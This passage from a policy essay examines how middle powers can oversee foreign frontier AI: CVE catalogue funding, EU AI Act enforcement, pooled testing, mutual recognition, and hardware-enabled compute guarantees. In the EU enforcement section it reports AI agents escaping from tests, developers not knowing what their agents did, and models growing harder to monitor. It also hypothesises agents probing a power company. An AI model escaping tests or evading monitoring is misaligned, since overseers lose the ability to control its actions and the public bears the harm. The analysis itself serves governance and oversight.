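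The second funding crisis many people expected in March 2026 did not happen. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and unnamed sources said the programme had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). This should make an accidental lapse less likely, but it does not give foreign users any say over the budget.

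### Flaws found by AI

By then the catalogue had a different problem, because AI models, including those in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, were finding flaws faster than people could check them. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an industry association, expected about 50,000 new records that year. By June it expected nearly 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The programme had passed that figure by 18 September, and one forecast now puts the year's total at about 96,000 (SC Media, *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise*, 2026), which would be twice the number in 2025.

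These totals exaggerate the danger somewhat. Some organisations have been adding old flaws, and FIRST found that the share of flaws needing urgent fixes held steady through the first part of the year. But someone still has to identify the urgent ones. FIRST notes that a fall in the published count often means staff are on holiday or ill.

In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the records. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said the plan ignored the most important problem (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A growing share of new records don't identify the affected product in a form computers can read, so a hospital's scanner may miss a flaw already in the catalogue. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck complained that CISA could already measure much of what it proposed to track but did not publish the results. *CISA's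 CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported in November that the plan had no deadlines and that critics still saw the programme as a single point of failure.

Other reforms are at an early stage. CISA wants AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to play a larger part in the programme. The US government has also started Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate the response to flaws found by AI. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, though the scheme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

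### Denial and neglect

Europe built Galileo largely because it feared that the United States would deliberately deny it access to GPS. The United States had openly degraded the civilian signal for a decade and intended to keep the power to block it in a war. The CVE crisis most likely resulted from neglect by an agency in the middle of large cuts, not from a similar motive. American companies and agencies depend on the catalogue as much as anyone, and the government had nothing obvious to gain from harming it.

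Neglect is harder to explain with the repeated game, in which a guarantor keeps its word if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. By that reasoning the catalogue should have been safe, because a lapse would have saved little money and done enormous damage. But a client is protected only if someone in the guarantor's government compares the losses with the gains, and in April 2025 nobody with the power to act seems to have done so until the last day.

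Neglect, however, is often easier to reverse than deliberate denial. A lapse in the software flaw records would have hurt Americans immediately, so foreign users had powerful allies in Washington without asking for help. Jamming GPS over a distant country would not affect drivers in the United States, and Americans might not object.

Clients of AI oversight have reason to fear both denial and neglect. The June 2026 export order was a case of denial. It would be neglect if an American testing centre lost its best staff or quietly ran fewer tests. Clients might take a long time to notice, because outsiders can't count the tests that were never run on an unreleased model the way they can count incomplete records in a public catalogue.

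### Paying for a second supplier

A second AI tester would cost far less than Galileo but more than the catalogue. Britain's AI Security Institute had about $480 million in funding by May 2026, which is roughly 4% of what Galileo cost and about eight times the value of the MITRE contract for the catalogue. These figures cover different periods, so they show only the rough scale.

| Service | Cost of one supplier | What a second supplier needs | Can the guarantor stop it? |
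|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | About $11 billion (Galileo, 1994–2020) | Satellites, ground stations and radio frequencies | Not easily, though it can dispute frequencies and jam signals locally |
| Catalogue of software flaws | $57.8 million (MITRE contract) | Public records and people to check new ones | No |
| Testing of frontier models | About $480 million (British institute) | Specialists, computing and access to the models | Yes, by withholding access |

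A rival catalogue is easy to start because anyone can copy the existing public records, and a researcher who finds a new flaw can report it to two catalogues as easily as one. Getting everybody to use the same numbers is harder. If three catalogues gave one flaw three different numbers, the hospital in Leeds would have to compare descriptions again, unless the catalogues carefully linked their records.

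A testing institute is more like EGNOS, the smaller European project that began alongside Galileo. EGNOS uses ground stations across Europe to check GPS signals, then sends out corrections and an assessment of the signals' reliability. Making it operational cost $765 million, double the first estimate but a small fraction of Galileo's cost. Europe could check GPS this way without American permission because the satellites broadcast to everyone.

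Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it on the same terms as everyone else. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and a tester needs an invitation to examine it before release, so more funding would not have got Britain early access to Mythos 5.1.

To escape this problem as Europe did with GPS, a client would need its own frontier model. That would be much harder to sustain than a satellite system because the client would have to keep paying for new models. A frontier model may fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite can stay useful for more than a decade.

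## What dependent states can do instead

A government without a frontier developer may still have things that American companies or officials want, such as customers, chipmaking machines, skilled testers and sites for data centres. It can use these to recover some of the four tasks of oversight: access to models, testing, judging acceptable risk, and the power to act. It can regulate the models sold in its market, pool testers with other countries, recognise foreign test results, bargain for access, or help build a model.

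### What governments have enacted so far

Middle powers have written a great deal about general-purpose AI but made little of it binding. Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only 85 of these provisions are binding, and the European Union and Brazil account for 44 of them. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, though EU law applies in France and Germany.

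Even binding rules often don't apply to developers. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in statutes on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the company that provides a general-purpose model. Only the EU and South Korea legally require developers to evaluate their models, and their rules cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, with two further tests, so its rules exclude models between the two figures that the EU presumes to be systemic risks.

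Countries without such laws can work through regulators they already have. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance on AI can expect questions at the next inspection, and in the United Arab Emirates it risks losing its licence. This approach is quick and cheap, but a financial supervisor has power only over financial firms, so it can tell a bank to test a model before using it but can't make Anthropic fix the model.

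### Legal power over models sold at home

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to correct problems, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

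The office first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. In the first, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

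On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

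Better reporting by each company would not give the Commission an overall picture. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires one party to report on what it controls, and that no law requires anyone to combine the reports. If agents from three developers each probed the same power company, each developer might report one minor incident and nobody would notice the pattern.

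The office is also short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's finding that the office's projected staff and budget look inadequate. It also cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Even if each cost €200,000 a year, the total would be €32 million a year, which Europe could easily afford.

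Political pressure may be harder to overcome. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht expects enforcement to fail once it becomes burdensome, because a developer can ask the US government for help and Europe has to fear retaliation. He also doubts that the Act reveals much more about models than Californian law already does. Events since August have not settled whether enforcement will fail. The companies answered the first requests, but answering questions requires little of them. In November, campaigners were still urging the Commission to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

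Removing a model would hurt Europe too, because hospitals would have to replace it at short notice. The better a model is than the available substitutes, the less believable the threat to remove it.

Whether European enforcement would protect people elsewhere depends on what developers have to change. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of this debate. A developer can give Europe detailed paperwork and other countries much less, because the model stays the same. That paperwork wouldn't help a nurse in Nairobi. But if the developer has to retrain the model or strengthen its safeguards, keeping a separate version for Europe may cost more than using the safer one everywhere, in which case the nurse would benefit too.

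### Pooling testers

Most countries can't match the EU's market, but they can share the cost of testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten member governments, according to Rasser. They include Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and, at least on paper, the United States. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes it as a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, "not designed for political action".

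A shared institute would be cheap. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped American testing centre would need about $84 million a year. Ten governments could fund an equally good one for $8.4 million a year each. Members could also specialise so that they didn't all make the same mistakes. For example, Kenyan testers could check models' medical advice in Swahili while Japanese testers examined how models control factory equipment.

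The pool would still need an invitation to test closed models before release. Rasser observes that most allied institutes also lack the computing power and security-cleared staff to review frontier models.

In November 2026 Canada, France and four other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when things go wrong. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this, and the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

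Canada wants a permanent "technology stability board", modelled on the international board that monitors the financial system. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). In September, twenty countries proposed that UN members explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models reach dangerous capabilities. On the same day, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

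By 3 December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon was calling the board urgent but would not confirm that it would go ahead (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). The financial body the board is modelled on also makes recommendations, so a similar board would improve testing and advice without giving its members power over developers.

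The existing network could do some useful work without seeing unreleased models. It could combine incident reports from every developer, which would help fill the gap Virkkunen complained about. Chatham House also wants the network to support response teams that can work across borders in a crisis.

### Recognising each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, authorities accept each other's test results, so a developer does not have to repeat the same work in every country. Rasser wants the United States to pass a law creating an AI security review agency, so that US results are worth recognising. The agency would examine frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a claim before ordering a temporary remedy, and 30 days to justify that remedy in writing.

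The agency would get its funding from Congress instead of the industry, and its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms. It would also have to publish unclassified findings. These safeguards mainly protect Americans from capture of the agency, but the published findings would also help a foreign client check its guarantor's work, which it can rarely do now.

Rasser thinks allies would join because they already depend on American models and can't generate the same information alone. Their companies would also avoid a separate review in each country. He proposes that governments first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and eventually align export controls.

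The aviation example suggests that common standards should come earlier, because AI regulators have not yet agreed on what counts as a pass. Even the EU and South Korea disagree about which models to examine. Governments could start by accepting each other's test data, which would avoid some duplicated work, while still making their own decisions about risk.

CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) judged in April that a grand transatlantic bargain on AI was not feasible for now. The United States and the EU have committed to pursuing a narrower agreement on mutual recognition in cybersecurity, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A dependent state should keep the right to refuse an AI model whatever agreement it signs, as Europe did with the 737 MAX.

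### Steering development or preparing for it

Leicht thinks all of this is misdirected if the purpose is to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He argues that no American government will let other countries decide what happens in its AI industry, and that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. Trump's speech in September fits that prediction. Leicht also thinks that campaigners who ask a government to put a global mission above its national interest lose influence over decisions they could have improved.

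He recommends that middle powers secure access to frontier AI and prepare for its harms. They could invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and protect workers whose income might otherwise flow to American developers. He expects misuse to hit middle powers early, because their governments are less prepared and their populations are rich enough to attract criminals.

This kind of resilience recovers none of the four tasks, but it makes the guarantor's failures less damaging. In the earlier example, a client's own testing institute was worth its cost if the chance of the guarantor failing was above 2%. If better defences halved the loss from a failure, that threshold would rise to 4%.

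The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose a coalition of middle powers to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Leicht praises them for being honest about what this would take, which in his account includes threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He thinks the plan could not work because it offers no way to back out and each member would gain a lot by defecting.

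However, Leicht's own strategy would not help much if the coalition's supporters are right that people are likely to lose control of superintelligence. A country with excellent access and well-patched hospitals would suffer the disaster along with everyone else. That danger would make the coalition's goal more important but would not solve the problem of defection. A government that takes it seriously could support work on verification and an agreement between Washington and Beijing without threatening anybody's data centres.

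Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht that most of these countries already focus on deployment. The great majority of their legislation concerns government purchasing, online platforms, banks and other uses of AI. But many of these rules are weak or voluntary, so the countries share Leicht's focus but have not yet built much of the protection he wants.

### Bargaining for access

Tom Davidson of Forethought advises middle powers to help the United States beat China to superintelligence in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. He wants their companies to get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces to get comparable access. Middle powers could host secure data centres for American developers, which would also strengthen those developers' position against the US government.

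Davidson also suggests that a dependent country use a lot of American AI, because a developer would then lose more revenue by cutting the country off. But the country would lose more as well, and a government that had rebuilt its tax system around one model could hardly threaten to stop using it.

Brookings warns against using supply chains to apply pressure, as Davidson would by threatening to send chips to China, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The United States could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage cooperation. Brookings hopes that mutual dependence will be enough to restrain both sides.

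Even cautious cooperation might annoy Washington. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply-chain agreement with 24 signatories. The draft warned that membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Officials may never have sent it, but Brookings notes that the wording could cover a project unrelated to China.

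Chatham House also wants middle powers to keep some distance from both superpowers. It says a close relationship with one of them brings benefits but does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It recommends that middle powers negotiate as a bloc and appeal to AI companies' interests, such as customers' trust and a stable market.

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, concentrates on the terms of supply. He distinguishes three risks and suggests a different response to each:

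- A supplier may raise its prices or offer a worse product. A client can protect itself by making sure its software works with several companies' models.
- Computing power may run short, and the supplier may reserve it for other customers. Nobody can stockpile AI, but a client can buy from data centres in several countries.
- The exporting country may cut the client off completely. Secure data centres at home could keep national security systems running, and European allies could share a weaker model, such as one from Mistral, as a fallback.

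These are sensible precautions, but a hospital could have three reliable suppliers and still know nothing about how well they had tested their models. A government has to bargain for oversight as well as supply. It could ask for test results, prompt notice of incidents and early access for its own testers in the same contract that promises a developer land and electricity. It should also expect an American export order to override any of the developer's promises.

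### Building models jointly

The most expensive course is to stop depending on foreign models. Leicht thinks middle powers can't do this at the frontier, because they are far behind in money, energy, chips and talent, and the leaders keep advancing. The most ambitious projects elsewhere would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He especially worries about slow failure, in which a government waits for its national champion to catch up and meanwhile makes its own offices use worse products.

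Brookings accepts that middle powers can't match the United States or China in every area. Under its "modular sovereignty" proposal, they would pool large training runs, computing and testing, while each country kept control over how it used the results. They would concentrate on robotics and industrial AI for places such as power grids, railways and hospitals, where buyers care a lot about who controls the system. Unlike Belfield's allied partnership, the proposal would not put the United States in charge.

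Even this narrower effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Brookings thinks the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. It therefore proposes that governments commit some of their ordinary purchasing to the project. Public bodies in the EU alone spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases. Companies could borrow against those orders, as Airbus did with early orders for its aircraft.

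Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that aims to produce a general model around 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so the US government could still put pressure on it. Europe's planned AI "gigafactories" won't open until roughly mid-2028.

A jointly owned model would let its owners carry out all four tasks of oversight, though only for that one, so it would not protect them from attackers who used an American model. But its engineers would gain the kind of experience that the 1946 consultants wanted atomic inspectors to have.

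| Course | Likely cost to the client | Time needed | Tasks it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law over models sold at home | Tens of millions of euros a year for staff, plus possible retaliation | About two years in the EU, from the Act to the first enforcement | Access, judgment and power to act within the home market, and testing if the regulator has enough experts |
| Pooled testing | Millions of dollars a year for each member | Months for open-weight models, but uncertain for closed ones | Testing |
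| Mutual recognition | Low | Probably years, because the US would first have to pass a law | Test results, and judgment if the client can still refuse a model |
| Bargaining | Chips, investment, sites or political support | Months to agree terms, and years to build data centres | Access, and other tasks only if the contract includes them |
| Joint models | Probably hundreds of billions of dollars | Until about 2030 or later | All four, for the joint model only |

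For most middle powers, pooled testing and a stronger mandate for their existing regulators look like the best value. Both are cheap enough to try immediately and would still be useful if a deal with Washington fell through. A country with a large market or an essential place in the chip supply chain can ask for more.

### Chips that prove compliance

Most of these options leave a dependent state trusting somebody's account of what happens inside an American data centre. Davidson's plan would eventually require much more trust. If the United States became dominant, he would want American superintelligence to refuse to help the country crush others. He admits this would be extremely hard to verify, because outsiders would have to know that Americans could not retrain the system, replace it or switch it off.

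Computer chips might supply some of the evidence for more limited promises. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and enclosing both in a tamper-resistant case. The processor would monitor how the owner used the chip. It could then block work that broke certain rules, or produce a signed statement that the owner had followed them. Anyone could inspect the design and software, but the owner's model and data would stay private.

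Suppose the United States and four allies agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model until two testing institutes have approved the training plan. The guarantee processors count the operations used across the data centre. When the count reaches the limit, they check for digital signatures from both institutes and stop the training if either is missing. The allies never see the model's weights, and they don't have to rely on the developer to report how much computing it used.

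Governments could also agree on a safety test and have the guarantee processors confirm that the developer ran it on the right model. That would recover part of a client's access and testing. The chips could enforce a limit too, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under one, chips only provide evidence, and governments decide how to respond to violations. Under the other, chips enforce rules automatically, and the parties can change the rules by signing an update. If Washington could sign an update alone, it could shut down every allied data centre that used these chips. If an update needed four signatures out of five, no government could change the rules alone, though four could still outvote the fifth.

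Such rules could help protect a country's sovereignty, for example by guaranteeing that chips in Japan kept running as long as Japan stayed within the agreed limits. They could also help maintain a balance of power by capping how much computing each country used for military AI or a single training run. Aarne and Petrie argue from game theory that a comprehensive agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how much they fear a catastrophe. Those assumptions might not hold for a government that expected to win an AI race safely.

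The proposal is still far from a system that rival governments could rely on. The enclosure would have to withstand a state that owned thousands of the chips and could destroy many while learning to open one. Clients would also need to be sure that the manufacturer had not added a backdoor. AI chips already in use lack these devices, so the parties to an agreement would have to track or retire them. A developer might also find ways to train a dangerous model with less computing than the limit allowed. Even a perfect device would prove only that a developer had run the agreed test, which might be a poor one.

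If these problems can be solved, the countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment would be in the best position to demand such devices. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could make the devices a condition of future sales, but only while the United States still needed what they sell.
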